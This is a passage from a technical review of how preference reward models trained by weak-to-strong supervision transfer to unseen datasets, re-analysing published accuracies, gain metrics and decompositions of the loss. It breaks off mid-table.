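Translating the answers reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. Randomly inserting, deleting and replacing words produced a similar pattern, and even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than the researchers expected.

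In this task, the prompt contains the text being summarized, so a model that checks summaries against the text should do badly when the text is nonsense. The small loss suggests that the model mostly judged the summaries on their own, for example by how well they read. A model can perform well after a change of prompts because it makes little use of them, so a small loss doesn't by itself show robustness.

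LeVine and colleagues also found that the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 14.5 points on the original data to 20.0 points when only the answers were translated. With slightly altered answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. If weak teachers behave the same way, a shift before labelling would give the student soft labels that are wrong and confident. Their method for flagging unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone was not very reliable. It ranked a pair with translated answers as more unusual than an English pair about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

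Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, took more care to hold the labelling policy fixed. To change the prompts, they trained models on comparisons of Reddit post summaries and tested them on news article summaries labelled by the same annotators. To change the answers, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts and had two versions of Llama 3 write new answers, which GPT-4 then labelled using the original dataset's protocol.

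They wanted to compare two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model has an extra output layer that produces the score. An implicit one is a language model trained by DPO, and its score for an answer is

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model after training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before it, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score is high if training made the answer more probable. The explicit models were more accurate under both kinds of shift.

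In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) revisited the comparison with six language models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback. To shift the answers, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test answers or translate them into French or Spanish. They also tested the models on mathematics and code.

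| Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, reworded or translated answers | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The explicit reward models did better when only the wording changed, and the implicit ones did better when the subject changed. Calling either kind more robust therefore makes little sense unless we say which shift we mean.

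Both drops in the explicit models' accuracy measure more than brittleness. Rewording may remove the clarity or polish that made GPT-4 prefer an answer, so some of the original labels may no longer hold. Moving to mathematics and code changes the prompts and answers, and probably the policy too, because UltraFeedback's ratings cover more than correctness.

A simpler experiment by Razin and colleagues avoids these doubts. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four ways of agreeing, and the rejected ones were four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these answers perfectly. The researchers then paraphrased the answers without changing whether they expressed agreement. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right.

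An accuracy of 2% means that the implicit models ranked nearly every pair backwards. Their scores depend on the probability of particular words, and training that raises the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning. The correct rule had not changed here, so the failure came entirely from the models.

### Six datasets that differ in several ways at once

Ordinary preference datasets don't differ so neatly. Le and colleagues use three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, and test transfer only within each category. They measure lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments a language model processes.

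| Dataset | Training pairs | Average prompt (tokens) | Average preferred answer (tokens) | Preferred answer is longer | Basis of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 115,396 | 162 | 56 | 59% | People chose between two answers |
| HelpSteer3 | 17,708 | 565 | 389 | 56% | Several people graded each preference |
| UltraFeedback | 53,748 | 182 | 275 | 56% | GPT-4 rated answers on several criteria |
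| Anthropic Harmless | 42,254 | 149 | 38 | 43% | People chose between two answers |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 61 | 82 | 38% | Preference for the safer answer |
| RAIL | 7,862 | 137 | 47 | 34% | Several responsible-AI criteria |

When a model is trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the prompts become less than a third as long and the preferred answers about a seventh as long. The labels also come from different annotators, who made a simple choice instead of giving grades as HelpSteer3's did. Moving from HelpSteer3 to UltraFeedback replaces human annotators with a language model. The sources also differ in size, by a factor of almost 15 between Anthropic Helpful and RAIL, so some may produce better models only because they have more training data.

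Annotators chose the longer answer more than half the time in all three helpfulness datasets and less than half the time in all three harmlessness datasets, so a model that judged by length could transfer between datasets in the same category.

Le and colleagues call this a compound shift and say that their results can't separate the effects of prompts, answers and policy. The design is still useful, because a developer who applies a reward model to new data will usually face all these changes together. But if a student does badly on a target dataset, the result alone doesn't show whether the student learned a poor rule or the two sets of annotators wanted different things.

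The target dataset may also be harder. Lin and colleagues trained a reward model with two billion parameters on UltraFeedback, where it scored 77.7%. It scored 74.4% on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which users picked the better of two answers. The same kind of model trained on Chatbot Arena itself scored only 74.1%, so training on UltraFeedback does not explain the three-point drop. On HH-RLHF, the UltraFeedback model scored 58.0%, while a model trained on HH-RLHF scored 70.4%. Training on the wrong dataset lowered the score here, though a conflict of policies could still explain some of the difference.

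### How much do annotators agree?

One reason a dataset can be hard is that its annotators disagree with one another. Suppose that, for every pair, a share $p$ of annotators would choose the more popular answer. Two annotators picked at random then agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2.$$

If annotators agree on 68% of pairs, even an ideal reward model that always chose the more popular answer would match one annotator's labels only 80% of the time.

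An 80% ceiling is the optimistic case, because real annotators find some pairs obvious and others almost impossible to decide. If they were unanimous on 36% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, they would still agree 68% of the time, but the best possible accuracy would also be 68%. A 68% agreement rate therefore puts the ceiling between 68% and 80%. Using the majority vote of several annotators as the label would raise the ceiling.

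Le and colleagues don't report agreement rates for their six datasets, so we can't tell whether the 72.6% that their Llama model reached on Anthropic Helpful with gold labels is close to the best possible score or far below it.

Agreement rates would also help to measure how much two labeling policies conflict. A researcher could take a few hundred pairs from the target dataset, have new annotators label them under the source dataset's instructions, and compare the results with the existing labels. With 400 pairs, a disagreement rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about four points. Some of that disagreement would be ordinary variation between people, so a second group should label the same pairs under the target's own instructions. Only disagreement beyond the second group's rate would count as a conflict between the policies, and no student could be expected to overcome it.

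## Do gains over the teacher carry over to unseen preference datasets?

Gains over the teacher usually carried over to unseen datasets in the transfer experiment by Le and colleagues. Naive students scored below their teachers in only one of 24 tests on unseen datasets, and their average gain was larger there than on the dataset they had trained on. Yet Le and colleagues conclude that students can look successful on familiar data while "failing to transfer across preference datasets". Both are true, because a student can beat its teacher on new data and still judge that data badly.

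### Six sources, two model families, four kinds of student

For each of the three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets described above, Le and colleagues used the matched procedure to train a teacher, a source-gold model and several students. They then tested each model on its source dataset (a matched test) and on the two other datasets in the same category (transfers to target datasets). With six source datasets and two model families, Llama and Qwen, this gives 12 matched tests and 24 transfers for each type of student. Each accuracy is the mean of three runs with different random seeds.

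The researchers trained all the models with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. They made three passes through the data and kept the final version of each model.

The four types of student are the naive, confidence-based (with the extra loss term), SEAM and ANCHOR students compared earlier. All learn from the teacher's soft labels except the SEAM student, which has its own labels.

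The origin of RAIL, one of the six datasets, is unclear. Le and colleagues cite *RAIL in the Wild* (2025), in which Verma, Prasun and colleagues scored conversations with Anthropic's Claude on eight dimensions such as fairness, safety and privacy. That paper describes no pairs of answers with one marked as preferred, so it doesn't explain how the 7,862 training pairs were labelled. RAIL is the source or the target in eight of the 24 transfers. The averages below include those eight, but the main result doesn't depend on them.

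### Three measures of gain

Let $A_w(S,E)$ be the accuracy on dataset $E$ of a teacher trained on source dataset $S$, and let $A_m(S,E)$ be the accuracy of its student. Weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG) compares them on the source:

$$\text{WRG}(S)=A_m(S,S)-A_w(S,S).$$

Absolute OOD gain (AOG) makes the same comparison on a target dataset $T$:

$$\text{AOG}(S,T)=A_m(S,T)-A_w(S,T).$$

Net transfer score (NTS) starts from AOG and subtracts any loss on the source:

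$$\text{NTS}(S,T)=\text{AOG}(S,T)-\max\big(0,\;A_w(S,S)-A_m(S,S)\big).$$

NTS equals AOG if the student at least matches its teacher on the source dataset, but is three points lower than AOG if the student falls three points below its teacher there. Le and colleagues added this penalty because they consider a gain on new data desirable only if the student stays reliable on the data it learned from. Without it, a method could score well by sacrificing performance on the source dataset.

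They credit WRG to Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who proved when a student must improve on its teacher. Their theorem concerns squared error rather than accuracy. Write $f$ for the correct score, $t$ for the teacher's score, $s$ for the student's, and $P$ for the distribution of the data. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[(s-f)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[(t-f)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}_P\big[(s-t)^2\big].$$

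The last term, the misfit, measures how far the student remains from the labels it trained on. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least that amount. The proof requires the student to find the best fit to the teacher's labels within a convex set of functions that contains the correct answer. Retraining only a model's last linear layer meets the convexity condition, but LoRA training generally doesn't, so the theorem can guide expectations for the preference experiments but doesn't guarantee their results.

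Every average in the inequality is over the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds when the data change. Suppose every answer deserves a score of 10, and the student is too simple to give different answers different scores. The teacher gives short answers 10 and long ones 12. If half the source answers are long, the student fits the teacher best by giving every answer 11. The teacher's mean squared error is then 2 and the student's is 1, so the student's gain of 1 equals the misfit.

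On a target dataset of only short answers, the teacher's error is 0 and the student's is 1, so the student does worse. On a target dataset of only long answers, the teacher's error is 4 and the student's is 1, a gain of 3. The student gives the same score in all three cases, so its gain over the teacher changes because the teacher gets better or worse.

### From HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful

The three measures can diverge widely, as they do for the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The teacher scored 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful.

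| Student | Source accuracy (%) | Target accuracy (%) | WRG | AOG | NTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 75.74 | 54.42 | +1.71 | +1.46 | +1.46 |
| Confidence-based | 71.91 | 61.02 | −2.12 | +8.06 | +5.94 |
| SEAM | 58.36 | 62.91 | −15.67 | +9.95 | −5.72 |
| ANCHOR | 77.60 | 61.15 | +3.57 | +8.19 | +8.19 |

The naive student kept almost all of its gain over the teacher on the unseen dataset, 1.46 points compared with 1.71. But the teacher was barely better than guessing there. It ranked about 1,235 of the 2,332 test pairs correctly and the student ranked about 1,269, while random guessing would get 1,166 on average.

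The confidence-based student lost 2.12 points on the source and gained 8.06 on the target, so its NTS is 5.94. A developer who looked only at the matched test would have chosen the naive student, which was 6.6 points less accurate on Anthropic Helpful.

SEAM produced the most accurate student on the target and by far the least accurate on the source. It has the highest AOG in the table and the lowest NTS. Whether it transferred better or worse than the naive student depends on how much its lower source accuracy should count.

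None of the four students did well on Anthropic Helpful. Its annotators preferred the longer answer in 59% of pairs, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would score about 59% if the test pairs resemble the rest. The naive student scored below that, and the other three scored two to four points above it, although their AOGs of eight to ten points make their results look stronger.

### The headline against the full results

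A single transfer could be unusual, but Le and colleagues published the accuracies for every transfer. The table shows the naive students' gains over their teachers, in points, and lists the two targets in the order named.

| Source | Targets | Llama, source | Llama, targets | Qwen, source | Qwen, targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful; UltraFeedback | +1.71 | +1.46; +4.80 | −3.06 | −0.04; +0.17 |
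| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3; UltraFeedback | +3.13 | +4.59; +4.98 | +0.45 | +5.57; +5.15 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3; Anthropic Helpful | +1.74 | +5.79; +0.60 | −0.41 | +3.61; +1.37 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF; RAIL | +3.09 | +1.97; 0.00 | +1.48 | +2.05; +0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless; RAIL | +4.91 | +2.65; +2.26 | +0.82 | +1.35; +1.85 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless; PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.03 | +2.44; +2.04 | −0.51 | +1.53; +1.72 |

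The students beat their teachers in 22 of the 24 transfers and tied in one. In the other, from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, the Qwen student lost by 0.04 points, or about one test pair. On the source datasets, the students fell below their teachers in three of 12 tests.

The mean gain over the teacher was 2.43 points on unseen datasets and 1.20 on the source. Without RAIL, the means are 2.88 and 1.39. The Qwen students account for most of the difference, with an average loss of 0.2 points on the source and an average gain of 2.1 on unseen datasets. The Llama students gained about the same on both, averaging 2.6 points on the source and 2.8 on unseen datasets. Only the Llama models trained on harmlessness data show the pattern that the paper's title, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, suggests, with a mean gain of 3.0 points on the source and 1.9 on unseen datasets.

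A larger gain on unseen data doesn't mean that the students were better at judging it. Rearranging the definitions gives

$$\text{AOG}-\text{WRG}=\underbrace{\big[A_w(S,S)-A_w(S,T)\big]}_{\text{teacher's fall}}-\underbrace{\big[A_m(S,S)-A_m(S,T)\big]}_{\text{student's fall}}.$$

The student's gain over its teacher grows when the teacher loses more accuracy on unfamiliar data than the student does. On average, the teachers fell from 78.0% on their source datasets to 71.4% on the targets, while the naive students fell slightly less, from 79.2% to 73.9%. The source and target averages are comparable because each dataset serves once as a source and twice as a target in each model family, so easy and hard datasets have the same weight in both.

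The other methods give the headline more support. The table gives means over the same tests, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Student | Mean WRG | Mean AOG | Mean NTS | Transfers below the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.20 | +2.43 | +2.10 | 1 of 24 |
| Confidence-based | +0.65 | +2.53 | +1.97 | 5 of 24 |
| SEAM | −6.52 | +0.76 | −6.70 | 11 of 24 |
| ANCHOR | +2.32 | +3.36 | +3.36 | 1 of 24 |

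(For ANCHOR, some of the gains that Le and colleagues list don't match their accuracies. For Qwen from UltraFeedback to HelpSteer3, for example, they list a gain of 3.28 points, but the accuracies give 2.52. The discrepancies are all below one point and change the means by less than 0.1.)

The clearest case of this failure is a SEAM student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with Qwen models. It beat its teacher by 3.36 points on the source but fell 8.49 points below it on Anthropic Harmless, where its accuracy was 55.09%, not much better than chance. Someone using only a matched test would have chosen this student over the naive one, which gained only 0.82 points on the source but scored 64.93% on Anthropic Harmless.

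Across all four methods, students that beat their teachers on the source dataset fell below them on the target in only seven of 58 transfers, none of which involved a naive student. In 25 other transfers, a student did worse than its teacher on the source but better on the target. In these results, matched tests hid more successes than failures, at least if success means beating the teacher.

### Why the paper still speaks of failure

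Half of the naive students' 24 gains are below two points, and five are below one point, counting the loss and the tie. Le and colleagues give the Qwen student trained on Anthropic Harmless as an example of weak transfer, because it gained 1.48 points on the source dataset but only 0.52 on RAIL, or about five of RAIL's 973 test pairs.

Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance. If a teacher and student disagree on a fifth of the 2,332 test pairs in Anthropic Helpful, the difference in their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.9 points from the choice of test pairs alone. The naive Llama student's gain of 1.46 points could plausibly be luck. Running three seeds doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same test pairs.

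The published standard deviations over seeds are little help because about two in five are exactly 0.72 or 0.77 points and none is above 0.77, which is hard to explain as ordinary variation between runs. The main evidence that naive gains transfer is the consistency of the 24 results rather than any single one. This is weaker evidence than 24 independent tests would provide, since each student appears in two transfers and each test set in several.

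The same caution applies to examples of failure. Le and colleagues mention a confidence-based Qwen student that recovered 1,537.5% of the performance gap on PKU-SafeRLHF but had an NTS of −0.39 on Anthropic Harmless. The first figure is a percentage of the one-pair gap discussed earlier, and the second is a loss of about nine pairs out of 2,298. The student therefore did slightly better than its teacher on one dataset and slightly worse on the other.

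The students' low accuracy is a better reason to speak of failure. After training on HelpSteer3, the naive Llama student ranked 54.42% of Anthropic Helpful's pairs correctly, compared with 72.64% for the same strong model trained on Anthropic Helpful's gold labels. The student did beat its teacher, which scored 52.96%, but that doesn't help someone who needs a reward model for that data. Across all 24 transfers, naive students were on average 6.4 points below the strong model trained on the target dataset.

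The shortfall also shows up when a reward model chooses among several answers, which is closer to how developers use these models. Le and colleagues gave Llama reward models four candidate answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and counted how often the best one got the highest score, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing.

| Source dataset | Naive (%) | Confidence-based (%) | ANCHOR (%) |
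|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 53.55 | 52.84 | 55.47 |
| HelpSteer3 | 45.17 | 47.09 | 48.86 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 44.18 | 44.21 | 45.24 |

Naive students trained on the other two datasets picked the best answer eight or nine percentage points less often than the one trained on UltraFeedback. They still did far better than chance, so "fragile", which Le and colleagues also use, seems more accurate than "failing".

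Their results therefore support a narrower claim than the headline, which could be read as saying that the student's advantage disappears on new preference data. Naive weak-to-strong students keep their advantage over the teacher in most transfers, but it is small, and both models are much less accurate on the new data.

### What SEAM students learned

The accuracies suggest that SEAM students learned almost nothing specific to the source. Le and colleagues describe SEAM as trading accuracy on the source for transfer, and the Llama results from HelpSteer3 fit this description, with a loss of 15.67 points on the source and gains of 9.95 and 6.25 on the two targets. But a trade-off implies that the students gave up something they would otherwise have learned from the source and, in exchange, became better at judging other data.

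The table shows Qwen students' accuracy on each test dataset after training on that dataset and after training on one of the other two.

| Test dataset | Naive, same source (%) | Naive, other sources (%) | SEAM, same source (%) | SEAM, other sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 72.68 | 67.21; 70.82 | 64.15 | 62.19; 65.36 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 71.50 | 59.39; 63.46 | 67.63 | 67.63; 67.97 |
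| UltraFeedback | 76.56 | 67.59; 73.73 | 74.59 | 73.21; 74.07 |
| Anthropic Harmless | 73.28 | 64.93; 69.28 | 57.09 | 55.09; 56.96 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 88.79 | 90.02; 92.96 | 91.33 | 93.37; 92.31 |
| RAIL | 88.80 | 83.25; 83.35 | 79.03 | 81.19; 78.83 |

On Anthropic Helpful, the three SEAM students scored within 0.4 points of one another, although only one had trained on that dataset. The naive students' scores spanned 12 points. Averaged over both model families, naive students scored 79.2% on the dataset they had trained on and 73.9% on others. SEAM students scored 71.5% and 72.2%, so training on a dataset gave them no advantage on it.

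This makes sense given how SEAM produces labels. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Empowered and Aligned Weak Mastered Annotation for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start with 11 general principles, including that answers should be informative, logical, objective and free of risky information. For each pair, the method works like this:

1. The strong model picks the principle it considers most relevant and writes a short analysis of both answers in the light of it.
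2. It adds further principles one at a time, as long as each makes it more certain which answer is better.
3. The weak model reads the resulting analysis and chooses an answer.
4. After all the pairs have labels, the method discards the half with the least informative analyses.

The principles are the same for every dataset. Only the weak model's final choice could reflect the source annotators' preferences, and it makes that choice after reading an analysis based on general principles. The student apparently learns a general idea of a good answer. It sometimes does better than a teacher judging unfamiliar data, but usually does worse than a teacher trained on the dataset being judged.

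It would also explain why SEAM looked so much better in its original tests. On Anthropic Helpful, Li and colleagues reported 61.1% for the weak model and 68.6% for the SEAM student. On Anthropic Harmless, they reported 44.5% and 50.2%. In their own matched tests, Le and colleagues found losses of 3.42 to 14.71 points across the two datasets.

The weak models were probably very different. Li and colleagues used Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose chat model that scored below chance on Anthropic Harmless, so it had evidently not learned that dataset's labels. Le and colleagues trained their teachers on gold labels from each source, and those teachers scored 70–72% on Anthropic Harmless. In the original tests, SEAM's labels were only 57.8% accurate on that dataset, even after filtering. General principles improved on the labels of a weak model that hadn't learned the dataset, but they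 would have been a poor replacement for labels from a teacher trained on it.

SEAM may still be a good way to train a general-purpose judge. Li and colleagues also used their reward models to align the strong model by direct preference optimization. GPT-4 then compared the aligned model's answers to prompts from a separate safety dataset with the original model's answers. The aligned model won 73.5% of comparisons with SEAM, 32.8% with naive weak-to-strong training and 72.7% with a reward model trained on gold labels. But these results measure the final model's behaviour as judged by GPT-4 alone, and can't show that SEAM students learned the preferences in any particular dataset.

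### What AOG and NTS leave out

For a fixed source and target, AOG ranks students exactly as their accuracy on the target does, because the same teacher's score is subtracted from each. Comparisons between sources are less reliable, because a large AOG can result from a teacher that judges the new data very badly rather than a student that judges it well. On Anthropic Helpful, the confidence-based Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.02% and its teacher scored 52.96%, giving an AOG of 8.06. The naive Llama student trained on UltraFeedback scored higher on the same test pairs, at 62.74%, but its AOG was only 0.60 because its teacher scored 62.14%.

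The same problem affects averages. A method tested mostly on targets where teachers collapse will have a higher mean AOG than one tested where teachers do well, even if its students are less accurate. This doesn't distort the comparisons between methods in Le and colleagues' tables, because all four were tested with the same teachers on the same targets, but it would distort a comparison with another paper that used other datasets or a stronger teacher.

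NTS inherits this weakness and adds a choice of its own, which is to count one point lost on the source as equal to one point gained on the target. Nothing in the argument for a penalty requires that exchange rate. A more general version would be

$$\text{AOG}(S,T)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\;A_w(S,S)-A_m(S,S)\big),$$

where $\lambda=1$ gives NTS. In the HelpSteer3 example, SEAM scores $9.95-15.67\lambda$ and the naive student scores 1.46 whatever $\lambda$ is. SEAM is ahead if $\lambda$ is below about 0.54. The mean results are just as sensitive, with the confidence-based students ahead of the naive ones below about 0.43 and behind them above it.

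The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how a developer will use the reward model. If it will score familiar and new prompts in equal amounts, counting the losses equally is reasonable. If it will score only new prompts, source accuracy doesn't directly matter and $\lambda$ should be zero.

NTS is also asymmetric. If two students each gain two points on the target, but one gains five on the source and the other gains nothing there, both score 2. The student that gains on both is the better reward model for anyone who needs good performance on both datasets. NTS measures transfer with a deduction, not overall usefulness, so readers also need WRG.

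Because the formula deducts losses but ignores gains, noise lowers the score on average. If a student is exactly as good as its teacher and the two disagree on a fifth of HelpSteer3's 915 test pairs, the difference in their measured accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The student will appear worse half the time and lose points, with no gains to offset them when it appears better. The expected deduction is the standard error divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.6 points, which is larger than several of the naive students' AOGs. Smaller test sets make the deduction larger.

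The most debatable assumption is that accuracy on the source dataset is always worth having. Suppose that in a tenth of the pairs in both the source and target datasets, the answers are equally good but only one uses bullet points. The source annotators always choose the bulleted answer, and the target annotators always choose the plain one. A teacher that has learned to favour bullet points gets all of these pairs right on the source and all of them wrong on the target. A student that ignores formatting gets half right on each.

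This student scores five points below its teacher on the source and five points above it on the target, so its NTS is zero. Yet it has done what researchers hope for in weak-to-strong learning, because it followed the annotators' judgement of quality and dropped an irrelevant habit. If the aim is to learn what makes an answer good, the five points it lost by dropping that habit don't matter.

The argument for the penalty is that source accuracy usually reflects more than quirks. SEAM's student, for example, scores 58% on HelpSteer3 after training on it, so it has hardly learned what the annotators wanted. It is doubtful that any success it then has on Anthropic Helpful should be called transfer from HelpSteer3. A measure of transfer should distinguish this student from one that learned the source preferences and applied them elsewhere, and NTS does.

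A student can improve on unseen data without losing accuracy on the source, at least when the source is HelpSteer3 and the target is Anthropic Helpful. The confidence-based Llama student lost 2.12 points on the source and gained 8.06 on the target, but the ANCHOR student gained a similar 8.19 points on the target and also beat its teacher by 3.57 points on the source.

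## How much of the loss is caused by weak labels?

Weak labels account for about a fifth of the accuracy that naive students lose on unseen preference datasets. The rest would remain even if the strong model had learned from the source dataset's gold labels. We therefore can't attribute a low score on a target dataset to weak supervision without knowing how a strong model trained on those gold labels would have scored on the same pairs.

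### Splitting the gap

Le and colleagues measure the loss with the target-ceiling gap. This is the accuracy of the target-gold model (the strong model trained on the target's own gold labels) minus the student's accuracy on the same test pairs. For source $S$ and target $T$, they add and subtract the source-gold model's accuracy on the target:

$$
G_{S\to T}=\underbrace{A(\text{gold}_T,T)-A(\text{gold}_S,T)}_{\text{gold-transfer loss}}+\underbrace{A(\text{gold}_S,T)-A(\text{student}_S,T)}_{\text{weak-label loss}}.
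$$

The first term is what the strong model loses by learning from the wrong dataset, even with gold labels. The second is what it loses when a weak teacher's labels replace the gold ones.

The naive Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.42% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.22 points below the target-gold model's 72.64%. The source-gold model scored 60.98%, so 11.66 points of the gap are gold-transfer loss and 6.56 are weak-label loss. Even the source-gold model, which was trained on HelpSteer3's gold labels, did only slightly better than always picking the longer answer.

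The table gives the averages over all 24 transfers, in points. The last column shows how far each kind of student fell short of the source-gold model on the source dataset.

| Student | Gold-transfer loss | Weak-label loss | Target-ceiling gap | Shortfall on source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 5.22 | 1.15 | 6.37 | 1.01 |
| Confidence-based | 5.22 | 1.05 | 6.27 | 1.56 |
| SEAM | 5.22 | 2.83 | 8.05 | 8.73 |
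| ANCHOR | 5.22 | 0.23 | 5.45 | −0.11 |

The gold-transfer loss is the same in every row because it doesn't involve a student. For the naive method, it makes up 82% of the gap.

The naive student's shortfall was 1.01 points on familiar data and 1.15 on new data. The second figure should be much larger if weak labels did damage that only showed up on new data. On average, a matched test would have given about the right estimate of the loss caused by weak labels.

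The HelpSteer3 example, which Le and colleagues use to introduce the problem, is unrepresentative. Its weak-label loss of 6.56 points is the largest for naive students in any of the 24 transfers. With Qwen models, the naive student beat the source-gold model by 0.99 points on the same pair of datasets. Naive students beat the source-gold model on the target in nine of the 24 transfers, and the median weak-label loss is 0.9 points. Even if the 24 results were independent, the mean loss of 1.15 points would have a standard error of about 0.45, so the true mean loss could plausibly be between near zero and two points.

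### A different order gives a different answer

The decomposition changes the dataset first and the labels second. It could equally go the other way, and for a single transfer the order can matter a great deal. These are the four Llama models involved in the HelpSteer3 example, all tested on Anthropic Helpful:

| Trained on | Gold labels (%) | Weak labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.64 | 72.60 |
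| HelpSteer3 | 60.98 | 54.42 |

The split above changes the dataset first and then the labels, which attributes 6.56 points of the loss to weak labels. Changing the labels first attributes 0.04 points to weak labels and 18.18 to the change of dataset. Both calculations are correct. They differ because weak labels did almost no harm when the teacher and student learned from Anthropic Helpful, and considerable harm when they learned from HelpSteer3. It is therefore misleading to say that weak labels "caused" a fixed share of the 18 points.

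The averages depend much less on the choice of route. The second route attributes a mean of 1.01 points to weak labels, which is the naive students' shortfall on their own source datasets, and 5.36 points to the change of dataset. By either route, the change of dataset accounts for more than four fifths of the average gap.

### What else the weak-label loss measures

The second term isolates the effect of weak labels only if the student and the source-gold model differ in nothing else. That is roughly true of the naive student, but the ANCHOR student also trains with a drift penalty that the source-gold model lacks. Its weak-label loss of 0.23 points is therefore the harm from weak labels minus any benefit from the penalty. If the penalty also helps models trained on gold labels, as seems likely, the loss would be larger when measured against a source-gold model trained with the same penalty.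 Burns and colleagues avoided this problem by giving their source-gold model the students' extra training step.

The student and the source-gold model also have to train on the same amount of data. The student trained on half of each training set. If the source-gold model trained on all of it, some of the 1.15 points would come from extra examples rather than better labels.

A more serious limitation is that the teachers weren't very weak. On the target datasets, source-gold models beat them by only 3.6 points on average. A student that only matched its teacher would have had a weak-label loss of 3.6 points, so weak labels were unlikely to cause a large loss in this experiment.

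### When the target-gold model isn't a ceiling

The Llama model trained on RAIL's gold labels scored 96.48% on the 1,222 PKU-SafeRLHF test pairs (about 43 errors), while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own gold labels scored 89.28% (about 131 errors). The gold-transfer loss is therefore −7.20 points, which would mean that training on RAIL worked better for PKU-SafeRLHF than training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself.

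Qwen shows the same pattern (95.34% against 88.05%), and in both families, strong models trained on Anthropic Harmless also beat those trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. Even the one-billion-parameter Llama teacher trained on RAIL scored 93.62%. RAIL has less than a third as many training pairs as PKU-SafeRLHF, so more data can't explain its advantage. RAIL's origin is unclear, so it might contain pairs that resemble the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, but that wouldn't explain Anthropic Harmless's advantage.

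The most likely explanation is a problem with PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels. SEAM students, which learn from general principles, scored between 91% and 95% on the test set regardless of which dataset their training pairs came from, so the test labels seem easy to match for any model with a general sense of which answer is safer. All eight kinds of student trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs without the gold labels (four methods in two model families) beat the model trained with them. Errors in the gold training labels would explain both results if the test labels were cleaner. Relabelling a few hundred training pairs could test this.

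The target-gold model is not an upper bound for PKU-SafeRLHF. The four transfers to it from other datasets have gold-transfer losses of −3.36, −7.20, −5.16 and −7.29 points. These negative values lower the overall mean loss from 7.41 to 5.22 points and make harmlessness preferences look much easier to transfer than they are. The mean gold-transfer loss is 8.4 points for the helpfulness datasets and 2.0 for the harmlessness datasets, but the harmlessness mean rises to 5.9 when PKU-SafeRLHF is excluded as a target.

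One fix is to use the best strong model trained on any of the gold datasets as the reference for each target. This changes only the four PKU-SafeRLHF transfers and gives a mean gold-transfer loss of 6.4 points. That figure is slightly too high because picking the best of several models favours those that scored well by chance, but a poor reference model no longer cancels out real losses elsewhere.

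The weak-label loss doesn't depend on the target-gold model, so it stays at 1.15 points under this repair. With the better reference, weak labels account for about 15% of the naive students' gap instead of 18%, so the anomaly makes their share look too large.

### Why the raw drop misleads

A simpler measure of failed transfer is the drop from a model's accuracy on the source to its accuracy on the target. It doesn't require a target-gold model, but if the target test set is harder, it counts the resulting drop as failed transfer.

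The Llama model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's gold labels scored 89.28% on its own test set but 64.88% on Anthropic Harmless, a drop of 24.40 points. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless's gold labels scored only 72.54% on that same test set. So 16.74 points of the drop come from the gap between the two models' scores on their own test sets, and the other 7.66 come from training on PKU-SafeRLHF instead of Anthropic Harmless.

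Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, express this as

$$
\text{source drop}=\text{target drop}+\text{in-domain difference}.
$$

The source drop is the raw drop. The target drop uses a model trained on the target dataset as its reference. The in-domain difference compares the scores models reach on their own datasets. For gold-labelled reward models, the target drop is the gold-transfer loss.

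They tested more than 14,000 shifts across seven language tasks and found that a large source drop often reflected a harder target. In one task, GPT-4 had to identify opinions about particular features of a product or service, with four worked examples in the prompt. When the examples came from a different domain, GPT-4's largest source drop was 28.9 points and its largest target drop was 6.9.

The reverse error is just as easy to make. The accuracies in this table come from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), which reports an experiment with no weak teacher. Ordinary reward models learned from the labels that came with one of three datasets. Skywork is a collection of about 80,000 comparisons.

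| Test dataset | Trained on HH-RLHF (%) | Trained on Skywork (%) | Trained on UltraFeedback (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
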